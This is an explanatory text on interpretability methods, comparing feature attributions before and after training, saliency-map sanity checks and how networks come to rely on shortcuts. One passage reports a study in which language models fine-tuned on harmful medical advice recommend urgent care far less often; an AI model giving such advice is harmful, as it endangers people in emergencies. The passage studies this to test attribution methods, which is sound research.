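This assumes that a perfect correlation is attainable. If the human ceiling is 0.66, as it is for ClickMe, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 covers 20% of the distance to 1 but 63% of the distance to the ceiling. The formula also works only for gains, since Model A's fall of 0.3 would become −3, which has no clear meaning.

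### What delta attributions add up to

A model's integrated gradients add up to its score for the input $x$ minus its score for the baseline $b$, so we can subtract one model's total from the other's. If $D = S^{\text{new}} - S^{\text{ref}}$ is the change in the score, then

$$\sum_i \Delta a_i = \big[S^{\text{new}}(x) - S^{\text{new}}(b)\big] - \big[S^{\text{ref}}(x) - S^{\text{ref}}(b)\big] = D(x) - D(b)$$

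The delta attributions therefore add up to the change in the input's score minus the change in the baseline's score. Suppose the baseline is a black image, and training raises a picture's score for "pomeranian" from 2 to 5 and the black image's score from 0 to 1. The delta attributions then add up to 2, although the picture's score rose by 3. The remaining 1 is a general shift towards "pomeranian" that doesn't depend on anything in the picture, so it isn't attributed to any pixel.

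Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. For a delta attribution, the baseline should also have the same score before and after training. A black image may well score near zero before training but not afterwards.

They also require attributions to be linear, meaning that if a function is a weighted sum of two networks, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the networks' attributions. With weights of 1 and −1, the delta attribution is therefore exactly the integrated-gradients attribution of $D$. Input gradients and occlusion are linear too, so for all three methods we can read a delta attribution as an explanation of the difference between the two models. This is no longer true if we take absolute values or convert to shares before subtracting.

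### What has to stay the same

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist of ten things that a study should report about its attributions, including the output they explain, what counts as a feature, any rescaling, and the baseline. When researchers subtract one model's attributions from another's, these choices must also be the same for both models, or part of the difference will come from the procedure.

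The baseline is the easiest to get wrong. In the earlier dog photograph, switching from one baseline to another changed the lawn's attribution from 5 to 1. Using the first baseline before training and the second after would give a delta attribution of −4 even if the model had not changed. This mismatch can happen by accident if the two models rescale their inputs differently, because a pixel value of zero then represents a different shade of grey in each.

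The attributions from before and after training must explain the same output class for each input. Suppose training changes a photograph's top label from "tennis ball" to "pomeranian". If each model's attributions explain its own top label, subtracting them compares evidence for a ball with evidence for a dog. For comparisons with people, the true label is usually the right choice. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) uses it for text because the words that annotators highlight are meant to justify the true label.

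The sign of an attribution matters when a feature that supported an answer before training counts against it afterward. If the attribution goes from +2 to −2, the signed difference is −4, but the difference in absolute values is zero. Human importance maps usually show how much a feature matters but not which answer it supports, so researchers often discard the sign when comparing attributions with them. They can still find the features that changed sign by checking the signed attributions separately.

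The comparison also requires choosing a set of inputs to give both models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with the pretrained layers frozen and then with layers unfrozen. They compared saliency maps from the two phases only on the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. This filter rules out map changes that simply accompany a corrected mistake, but it also excludes every image whose classification changed, and the networks' reliance on features may have changed most on those images. The filter would make little sense with a random initialisation as the reference, because it would keep the images that an untrained network got right by luck.

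The same study shows how much the measured change depends on the attribution method and the score. Elangovan and Ting used LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both build a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer. Higher numbers in the table mean the maps changed less between the phases.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
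| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When change is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 changed least according to LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 changed least according to Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who claims how stable a network's explanations are must name the attribution method. Their correlations suggest that they must name the score too, because ResNet50V2 changed most by overlap and least by correlation, whichever attribution method was used.

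### Choosing the reference model

Each reference model answers a different question.

Comparing a trained network with its **random initialisation** shows the effect of all its training. Some of what a saliency map shows comes from the image, the architecture and the attribution method rather than from training. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the maps of trained networks with maps from the same networks after randomising all their weights. For one attribution method on a vision transformer, the two still had a rank correlation of 0.454. An untrained network's alignment score measures how much agreement with people these factors produce without training. Any single random initialisation is arbitrary, so it is better to average over several.

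The **pretrained model** is the natural reference for fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned network inherits many of the features it uses. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025), one network learned a task that depended on the left side of its images and came to ignore the right side almost completely. A second network reused the first, with only the output layer retrained for a task that depended on the right side. Integrated gradients showed that the second network had picked up features on the right but kept most of those on the left. Its attributions alone would not show that the features on the left were inherited.

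A network pretrained on photographs can't be used directly as the reference, because it has no output for "pneumonia" and so no score to attribute. One solution is to freeze the pretrained layers and train a new output layer first, as Elangovan and Ting did, then use that network as the reference. The change then shows what adjusting the inner layers added, and leaves out the effect of training the output layer.

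Comparing a network with an **earlier checkpoint** shows when a change happened. Delta attributions between successive checkpoints add up to the total delta attribution, and so do alignment changes to the total alignment change. Distances don't add up this way, because a network could drift a long way and end up where it started. One such distance is the drift that *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) computes as one minus the rank correlation between successive attributions.

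The last kind of reference is a **model given control training**, which matches the real training as closely as possible except for the factor being studied. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned language models on harmful medical advice and a control on correct medical advice, with identical settings. The harmful training significantly lowered the rate at which the smallest model recommended urgent care, but the control training did not. Comparison with the original model can show that something changed, but the control is needed to show that the bad advice caused it, rather than fine-tuning on medical text in general. To calculate the change in attributions, they subtracted the original model's scores. Subtracting the control's scores as well would show which shifts were specific to the bad advice.

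If the real and control trainings start from the same model, the starting score cancels out:

$$\big(A^{\text{new}} - A^{\text{start}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{control}} - A^{\text{start}}\big) = A^{\text{new}} - A^{\text{control}}$$

So the effect of the ingredient is simply the difference between two final levels.

### One model, three changes

The result can be several times larger or smaller depending on the reference chosen. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to answer questions about images while stating the coordinates of the evidence for each step. The model first learned from worked examples produced by a larger model that was given data on where people had looked. It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and proper format but used no gaze data. The control went through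 the same two stages, but its worked examples were produced without gaze data.

The score measured how well the stated coordinates predicted human fixations, in bits per fixation relative to a uniform map. The fully trained model scored 1.15.

| Reference model | Its score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.46 | +0.69 |
| Same model after the first stage | 0.84 | +0.31 |
| Control without gaze data | 0.99 | +0.16 |

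All three changes are correct. The model gained 0.69 bits in total, including 0.31 during the second stage. But the control gained 0.53 bits without any gaze data, so about three quarters of the total gain would probably have happened anyway. Only the remaining 0.16 bits are evidence that human gaze helped. For comparison, the fixations of half the human participants predicted those of the other half with a score of 1.97. The model's score is based on the locations it states, which may differ from the ones that affect its answer.

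A control can also be a poor baseline. In another version of the first stage, the worked examples had to include a step for every human fixation, and the resulting model scored 1.04. Its shuffled control, trained with fixations from the wrong images, scored 0.01. The difference of 1.03 is much larger than the gain of 0.58 over the original model, because the shuffled training destroyed the agreement the original model already had. A shuffled control shows that it matters which map goes with which image, but a control trained without the human data is better for estimating how much those data add. Here that control scored 0.71, which is 0.33 below the model trained with the human data.

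### Delta-Audit

*Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) provides the most detailed set of measures for delta attributions. It was designed as a quick check for people who replace one version of a model with another. Hemmat and Fatemi tested it on five older kinds of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours. For each kind, they ran three pairs of versions with different settings on three small datasets: measurements of breast tumours (30 features), chemical analyses of wine (13 features) and images of handwritten digits (64 pixels). This gave 45 combinations.

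The attributions came from occlusion, with the same baseline for both versions. The score was that of the class predicted by the new version. These are the main measures, where $D(x)$ is again the change in the input's score:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | $\sum_i \lvert\Delta a_i\rvert$ |
| Concentration | Share of the magnitude on the ten features that changed most |
| Top-ten overlap | Features in both versions' top ten, divided by features in either |
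| Redistribution | Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions' attribution shares |
| Conservation error | Average of $\lvert\sum_i \Delta a_i - D(x)\rvert$ |
| Coupling | Correlation, over inputs, between the magnitude and $\lvert D(x)\rvert$ |

Other measures test how much the delta attributions change when the inputs are noisy, the baseline is different, or two features are removed together.

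The coupling reached 0.998 when a support vector machine for the tumour data switched from one type of curve to another to separate the classes. The largest redistribution, 0.357, came from allowing deeper trees in gradient boosting on the same data. The average magnitude was 36.2 for random forests, 19.4 for nearest neighbours, 9.3 for gradient boosting, 4.2 for logistic regression and 2.2 for support vector machines.

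These averages can't be compared because the scores have different units. A support vector machine's score is a distance from the boundary between classes, and a random forest's score is the logarithm of the odds. With the constant of $10^{-9}$ in Hemmat and Fatemi's formula, a forest of 100 trees that all vote for the same class has a score of 20.7. If one tree changes its vote, the score drops to 4.6. Much of the forests' large average may come from jumps like this.

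Five pairs had a top-ten overlap of 1 and a conservation error of 0, which Hemmat and Fatemi interpret as the sign of a cosmetic update. But the two versions in each of these pairs should be the same model. Three pairs differ only in how the computer searches for the nearest neighbours. In the fourth, two rules for how many features a tree considers at each split both give 3 when there are 13 features. In the fifth, two settings of a support vector machine are equivalent once the data have been standardised. These results confirm that the measures give the expected values when nothing has changed, but they do not show how the measures respond to small real changes.

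The same two support vector machine settings should also coincide on the wine data, yet Hemmat and Fatemi list their coupling of 0.956 among the best results. That value is probably a correlation between rounding errors. Correlation ignores the size of the quantities, so coupling means little unless the magnitude is substantial.

The conservation error leaves out the baseline term derived above. Even with integrated gradients, the error would be zero only if the baseline's score had not changed. Logistic regression has a linear score, so its occlusion attributions add up exactly to $S(x) - S(b)$, and its average conservation error of 0.53 consists entirely of changes in the baseline's score. Comparing the sum with $D(x) - D(b)$ would fix the problem.

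Concentration has a similar weakness on small inputs. Hemmat and Fatemi report values of 1.00 on the wine data, but a change spread evenly over all 13 features would already score 0.77.

The paper suggests default thresholds for small tables of data, such as investigating any update with a redistribution above 0.15, but it doesn't test them on updates where the change in reliance was known. It also tests no deep networks, and the two models in each pair were trained separately, so neither was the starting point for the other. Because the paper uses no human importance maps, its measures show how far the attributions moved but not whether they moved towards the features that matter to people.

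## When does the change tell us more than the trained model's attributions?

The argument for measuring change has three premises:

1. A trained model's attribution map depends on the image, the attribution method, the network's architecture and its earlier training, as well as on the training we want to study.
2. One map can't show how much each of these contributed.
3. Comparing it with a reference model's map can isolate what the training contributed, as long as everything else is the same for both models.

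Suppose a network fine-tuned to recognise dog breeds has a saliency map that highlights the dog's face. Fine-tuning may have made the network rely on the face, or the pretrained network may already have relied on it. Or the attribution method may highlight sharp edges in any photograph, and a face has many. The map could look the same in all three cases, so the second premise follows from the first, but the other two premises need evidence.

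### What an untrained network's map contains

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In their **parameter randomisation test**, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each step with the original. In their **label randomisation test**, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

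Maps from input gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did the coarse maps from Grad-CAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM++. Guided Backprop failed the tests. It computes gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the input. Its map for an image of a junco, a small bird, stayed almost the same even when every parameter was random. On handwritten digits, it still highlighted most of the digit for a network that had memorised meaningless labels. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

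For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. The rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps remained similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible after several more steps. This is because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution and bright pixels tend to get large attributions, whatever the model's parameters are. For a digit on a black background, even random gradients therefore produce a map that shows the digit's shape.

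This is a problem for comparisons with people, because researchers who drop the sign of the attributions to match a human map discard the part that, in Adebayo and colleagues' test, depended most on training. A trained network could score well on alignment mainly because the object stands out from its background, and an untrained network might score nearly as well.

The architecture can also produce a plausible map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this happens in a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter positions around it gave a positive result. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform part of the image, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. As a result, even a random filter produces a kind of edge map.

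*GNN-VIEW* (2026) describes a more recent test on a weather model, using a Hurricane Laura case. The integrated-gradients maps of five randomised versions of the model correlated more with one another than with the trained model's map. The randomised versions shared no learning, so their common pattern must have come from the input, the architecture or the attribution method.

Some new methods still have the problem that Guided Backprop had. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes several attribution methods and tests them by randomising the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16. For one method, the maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00. For two others, the maps changed more than those of any established method in the comparison.

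If an attribution method ignores what the network has learned, its maps from before and after training will be nearly the same, so subtracting them can't show the effect of training. The near-zero difference does at least reveal the problem, whereas the trained model's map alone might look like a good explanation and even agree well with a human map.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Similarity between a trained network's map and a random network's map doesn't prove that the attribution method is at fault. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that when an image contains only a digit on an empty background, both networks could respond to the digit and both maps could be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the relevant evidence differs from what an untrained network's map would highlight. In one, they deleted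 the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, this network's Guided Backprop maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

They also paired small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so an espresso next to a baboon counted as "espresso". The maps for both the random and the pretrained network highlighted both photographs. After fine-tuning, both the gradient and Guided Backprop maps highlighted only the espresso. The final map suggests that the network now ignores the baboon, and comparing it with the pretrained network's map suggests that fine-tuning is the reason. The evidence consists of example images.

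Yona and Greenfeld define the causal effect of training on a map as the trained network's map minus the random network's map for the same image, averaged over the tasks that the image might belong to. For a single task, this is the delta attribution with the random initialisation as the reference. Their digits gave different results because Guided Backprop's delta attribution is close to zero when the task is to name the digit and far from zero when it is to detect a missing half.

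A large difference can be misleading too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy maps do best in the parameter randomisation test. If a method added fresh random noise to every map, its maps before and after randomisation would have little in common, so it would seem very sensitive to the parameters. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass so easily. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions with the highest attributions and found that Guided Backprop identified the regions that mattered to the output better than the gradient did, although it does worse in the randomisation test.

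A good attribution map should also stay the same if the network's behaviour does. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a completely different map would have been wrong. The maps from relevance propagation also correlated strongly with the original maps.

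They also argue that maps persist because random layers on top of trained ones tend to preserve the influence of large activations. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the large activations' total contribution is positive, the small activations contribute more at most about 3% of the time. By this account, regions that strongly activate the trained layers will usually still dominate the map.

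Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the parameters, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that do. Sarpong and Commey consider passing it necessary but not sufficient. The amount of change also depends on the architecture. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), randomisation changed the maps of ResNet-101 more than those of the smaller ResNet-18 for every method except Grad-CAM. For vision transformers, several methods' maps changed more in the smaller network. An architecture with larger delta attributions than another therefore hasn't necessarily learned more.

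### Training can remove what was already in the map

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why Guided Backprop and related methods reproduce the image. Many networks use units that are active only if the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. If we picture the image and each unit's weights as arrows, a unit is active when its arrow is less than 90 degrees from the image's. A gradient map adds the arrows of some active units and subtracts those of others, so they largely cancel. Guided Backprop discards the subtracted arrows. The remaining arrows all point to the image's side, and if there are many random ones, their sideways parts cancel and their sum points towards the image.

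Their proof for random weights covers a network with one hidden layer. They tested the idea on VGG16, which has many more layers, and found that random weights gave maps closer to the photograph than pretrained weights did. In the pretrained network's map of a bird, the leaves and branches faded while the edges of the bird remained. They also found that, in the higher layers, using only the weakest 10% of nonzero activations gave almost the same map as using only the strongest 10%, so large activations can't be the main reason that these maps persist, contrary to Binder and colleagues' explanation.

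In the bird example, the random network's map already contained the bird's edges, and training removed the background from the map. Someone who saw only the pretrained network's map might conclude that training had taught the network to pick out the edges, because the final map doesn't show what was removed. We can't determine from the maps whether the network's output also became less dependent on the leaves and branches.

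These results support the first premise, though Adebayo and colleagues' tests overstate it for some methods and images. Part of a trained network's map may well have been there before training, and the size of that part varies too much between cases to guess from the final map.

### "Headache" and "mild"

Ciaperoni and colleagues base their case for comparing models on the second premise. They argue that an attribution method applied only to the updated model can't show which features the earlier model already relied on. This is true however accurate the method is, because it has no information about the earlier model.

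Their main example is a language model with half a billion parameters, the smallest of those they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. They asked it for advice in 93 urgent situations and searched the responses for phrases that recommend urgent care. They fine-tuned the control, which they call the placebo model, on correct advice.

| Model | Recommended urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
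| Fine-tuned on harmful advice | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned on correct advice (placebo) | 36.6% |

The harmful training lowered the rate by 18.3 points (with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6 to 29.0). The placebo's increase wasn't statistically significant.

They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the response. For the prompt they present, "headache" had the highest attribution in the harmful model. But subtracting the original model's attributions showed that "mild" had gained the most, though "headache" had gained too. The gain for "mild" fits the change in behaviour, since a model that gives more weight to "mild" could be more likely to tell someone to wait. "Mild" also gained the most in all three repetitions of the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

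This is the clearest case in which the change and the final map highlight different features, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a single prompt, and "mild" might also have gained attribution in the placebo model. The attributions explain the words of generated responses, so if each model's attributions explained its own response, part of the difference would come from the responses being different.

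Ciaperoni and colleagues call such differences "primarily correlational" and say they don't establish the internal mechanism. To look for a cause, they compared the two models layer by layer and found that their internal activity differed most at the third-to-last layer. They then used activation patching, which copies one model's activity at a layer into the other model while it generates its response.

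| Model | Activity copied from | Urgent care before | Urgent care after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Original, third-to-last layer | 10.8% | 22.6% |
| Harmful | Original, third layer | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Original | Harmful, third-to-last layer | 29.0% | 10.8% |
| Placebo | Original, third-to-last layer | 36.6% | 28.0% |

Copying the late layer from the original model into the harmful one restored about two thirds of the lost recommendations, and copying it the other way reproduced the drop. Copying the early layer didn't help. This is good evidence that the late layer is responsible for much of the change in behaviour, but little evidence on whether the harmful model relies more on the word "mild". To test that directly, one could delete "mild" from the prompts and see whether the harmful model's advice changes more than the original's.

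They ran a similar test with other words on a larger model, with eight billion parameters. When they added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt, the original model recommended urgent care significantly more often, but the harmful model's rate only rose from 2.2% to 3.2%. A placebo model, this time fine-tuned on creative writing, didn't respond significantly either, so the harmful advice may not be what made the harmful model less responsive to the warning.

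Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that if they had compared only with the original model, they would have wrongly blamed the medical training. I'd put this less strongly, because the effect of the added words differed by 3.2 points between the two fine-tuned models, with an interval from 12.9 points in one direction to 7.5 in the other.

So the medical training may still have had a real effect. But the example shows why the third premise has its condition, since a fair reference for a fine-tuned model may have to be another fine-tuned model.

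Measuring the change is also useful for features inside the network, not only for words in the prompt. Of the 20 internal features whose activity changed most in the half-billion-parameter model, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the harmful model's 20 most active features, so a list of its most active features would have missed them all, as with the leaves and branches.

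### The case for the level

Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use needs to know what it relies on now. A pneumonia network that relies on metal tokens in the X-rays is equally unsafe whether that reliance came from pretraining or fine-tuning. In the medical example, the harmful training made the model much worse, but the original model recommended urgent care in only 29.0% of urgent situations. Even if the keyword search missed some recommendations, undoing the whole change would probably not have produced a model that people should consult in an emergency.

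Change is also harder to measure precisely, because it combines the errors of two estimates. If both alignment scores have a standard error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between their errors is $r$, the standard error of the change is

$$\sigma_{\Delta} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If the two scores have equal standard errors and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the change is 1.41 times that of either score. The change is more precise than either score only if the correlation between their errors, $r$, is above 0.5. Testing both models on the same images tends to raise $r$, because an image that lowers one model's score often lowers the other's. But the change may be much smaller than the final score, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. For example, if a score rises from 0.55 to 0.60, each with a standard error of 0.05, and $r$ is 0.5, the final score is twelve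 standard errors above zero and the change is only one.

Subtraction removes the contribution of the method or architecture only if that contribution is the same in both models. Suppose that a score equals a feature $x$ before training, and that after training it equals $3x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 3 beyond that. At $x = 2$, the gradient falls from 1 to 0, which suggests that the feature has stopped mattering, while occlusion with a baseline of zero rises from 2 to 3, which suggests that it matters more. The gradient fails only for the trained model, so subtraction leaves its error in the estimated effect of training.

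The effects of two stages of training may not simply add together either. A network might put 20% of its attribution on a dog's face before any training, 30% after pretraining alone, 30% after task training alone, and 70% after both. Task training then adds 10 points if it starts from the random network and 40 if it starts from the pretrained one, and each figure is correct only for its starting point.

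### When the reference is a random network

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a reason to doubt that subtracting a random network's gradients achieves much. To test whether randomness left over from the initialisation explained the poor quality of many gradient maps, they compared the gradient at every pixel before and after ordinary training on four image datasets. The gradients after training were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Shah et al. concluded that the initialisation plays little part in the final gradients.

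If the earlier gradients are a tenth as large as the later ones and uncorrelated with them, the delta attribution has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.995, with the trained network's map. In that case, we might as well use the trained network's map. Subtracting the earlier gradients also can't remove errors that arise during training, such as the tendency Shah and colleagues found for gradients to highlight places that matter only in other images.

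The alignment change can still be informative, because most alignment scores ignore the overall size of the attributions. Suppose only the first of two features matters to people, and training changes the gradients from (0.04, 0.01) to (0.6, 0.4). The delta attribution, (0.56, 0.39), is almost the same as the final map. But the share on the human-important feature has fallen from 80% to 60%, which the final map can't show. Gradients before and after training can also have similar absolute values even if their signed values are uncorrelated, as the integrated-gradients maps did in the randomisation test. In that case, the untrained network may already have a substantial alignment score.

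Shah and colleagues' result also applies only to a random reference. A pretrained network has already been trained, so its gradients may be about as large as the fine-tuned network's and closely related to them. Subtracting the pretrained network's gradients could then make a big difference.

### Which measure for which question

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does this model rely on a shortcut now? | Level |
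| Which of two finished models agrees better with people? | Level |
| Did fine-tuning introduce the reliance, or was it there already? | Change from the model before fine-tuning |
| Did human importance maps help, or just the extra training? | Difference from a control model |
| When during training did the reliance appear? | Change between checkpoints |
| Does the attribution method respond to what the network learned? | Change from a random network |
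| Did an attempt to remove a shortcut work well enough? | Both |
| Should an updated model replace the current one? | Both |

For the last two questions, either measure alone could lead to a bad decision. If an update lowers a shortcut's share of the attribution from 50% to 30%, that is a clear improvement, but the model may still be unfit for use. If an update to another model raises the share from 1% to 3%, the tripling is worth investigating, but that model may still be much safer than the first.

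## Why does training shift reliance from one feature to another?

Networks learn some features faster than others. A feature that the network learns quickly can dominate the output early in training, then be overtaken by one that predicts the label better. This happens in logistic regression with two features, a model simple enough that we can calculate every step.

### Two features in logistic regression

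Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often. The human-important feature $x_h$ is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. The shortcut $x_s$ is +3 or −3, and its sign matches the label 80% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent. The model's score is $S = w_h x_h + w_s x_s$, and the probability it gives to the label +1 is $1/(1+e^{-S})$. Both weights start at zero.

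At each update, gradient descent changes a weight by

$$\text{change in } w_j = \eta\cdot\text{mean}\!\left(y\,x_j\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{yS}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, so the examples it gets most wrong have the most influence. At zero weights this probability is ½ for every example, and the first update is simply $\eta/2$ times the mean of label times feature. That mean is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the human-important feature and 3 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 1.8 for the shortcut.

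After the first update, the shortcut therefore has twice the weight. Its value is also three times as large, so its contribution to the score (weight times feature) is six times as large. A larger scale increases both the update to the weight and the value that the weight multiplies.

At the optimum, scale no longer matters. Since the features are independent given the label, the best possible score adds up the log-odds from each one. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ should contribute $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is ln 19 = 2.94 for the human-important feature and ln 4 = 1.39 for the shortcut. The loss has only one minimum, so gradient descent gets there if its steps are small enough. With a learning rate of 0.1, the contributions develop like this:

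| Updates | Human-important feature | Shortcut | Human-important share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 23% |
| About 48 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |
| Optimum | 2.94 | 1.39 | 68% |

The same training run looks misaligned early and aligned late. The shortcut's contribution is larger at the optimum than after ten updates, so its share falls only because the human-important feature's contribution grows more. Accuracy changes more abruptly than the shares do, because the larger contribution determines the answer when the two features disagree. Accuracy therefore stays at 80% until the human-important feature's contribution overtakes the shortcut's, and is 95% afterwards.

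The attribution method affects when the reversal seems to happen. With a baseline of zero, occlusion and integrated gradients give the contributions in the table. Input gradients give only the weights, and the human-important feature already has the larger weight after about 12 updates.

Jain, Nobahari and colleagues solved a similar case exactly in *Bias in Motion* (2024), for a linear classifier with many inputs and a squared loss. In one of their examples, a spurious feature alone classifies 90% of the data correctly. The classifier lines up with this feature first and with the true rule later. Learning time is proportional to $1/(v+\Delta)$ for the spurious feature and $1/\Delta$ for the true rule, where $\Delta$ is the variance of the data in every direction and $v$ is the extra variance along the spurious direction. With $v = 16$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the classifier learns the spurious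 feature 161 times faster. The feature's influence almost disappears by the end of training because the true rule explains every label, whereas the shortcut in our example keeps about a third of the total contribution.

Jain and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs. Some networks did better on one group of images at first and on another group later, although this shows a shift between groups of images rather than between features.

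### Why a deep network may stay with the shortcut

In the logistic example, the reversal happens because the shortcut points to the wrong label 20% of the time, and those examples keep producing large updates. If both features always agreed with the label, the model would have the same error on every example, so the updates to the two weights would always be in the ratio 1 to 3. The shortcut would then supply 90% of the score after every update.

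The updates also shrink as the model improves. The probability of the wrong label falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 when the score is 4 in the right direction. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes how this hinders the learning of slower features. Once the network uses a fast feature to classify an example correctly, that example contributes little to the gradient, so the network learns little more from it about other features.

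Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses points on a plane that belong to two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a line could just separate the classes, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser didn't change this, but penalising large output scores restored the curved boundary. Using an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters, they also proved that strengthening one of two coupled features can lower the trained network's response to the other.

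*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case in which networks relied only on the simplest feature. Its artificial datasets contain several features that each predict the label perfectly, but the simpler ones need fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. Randomising the simplest feature reduced the networks' ability to rank the two classes to chance, while randomising all the complex features left it perfect. Adding more complex features made no difference.

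The same work introduced pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues could no longer decode the vehicle well in similar pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the 2020 experiments found no network that used the vehicle, even with larger networks, regularisation or ensembles. The 2026 work found such networks by treating the top-ranked components of a network as its most important features.

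A large network may be able to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. Logistic regression with two weights can't do this, so it can only reduce its remaining errors by giving the human-important feature more weight. A network with millions of parameters could use the shortcut for 80% of the training examples and memorise irrelevant details of the other 20%. Its training loss would then be close to zero, and further training would not make it rely more on the human-important feature.

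Early learning may also limit what a network can learn later. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, describe two phases in networks that start with small weights and use units that are either active or silent. In the first, the units' weights turn towards particular directions while the loss hardly falls. In the second, the loss falls faster, but which units are active for which inputs has largely settled, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. If a shortcut determined those directions, the second phase might do little to change them. ("Alignment" in their title refers to the directions of the weights, not to agreement with people.)

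A deep network's reliance on a shortcut isn't always permanent. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one task, the correct label was the product of ten entries, and a spurious feature, the product of four other entries, usually matched it. The networks saw new examples throughout training, so they couldn't succeed by memorising. They eventually learned the correct rule perfectly, even when the spurious feature matched the label 99% of the time. But learning took longer when the spurious feature was simpler, and the delay rose sharply once the feature's correlation with the label passed a certain strength.

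These networks also kept the spurious feature after learning the correct rule. Some units still responded to it, and their last-layer weights stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is why retraining the last layer on balanced data works so well, as it did for the bird pictures. Mostly separate units handle the two features, so retraining can reduce the weights of one group without losing the other.

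### Predictivity and availability

In the logistic example, the shortcut's advantage comes from its scale, not from how well it predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's **predictivity** is the probability that it indicates the correct label. Its **availability** is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They raised availability by making a feature larger in the input and lowered it by passing the feature through random nonlinear layers.

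They measured reliance with a grid of test inputs covering all combinations of the two features. If $\hat y_i$ is the network's answer on input $i$, and $s_i$ and $c_i$ are the answers that the shortcut and the intended feature would give, all coded as +1 or −1, their measure amounts to

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i s_i\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i c_i\Big|\right)$$

Shortcut reliance is 1 if the model's answers depend only on the shortcut and −1 if they depend only on the intended feature. Some reliance on a shortcut can be reasonable, since the shortcut carries information. The shortcut bias is therefore the model's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier.

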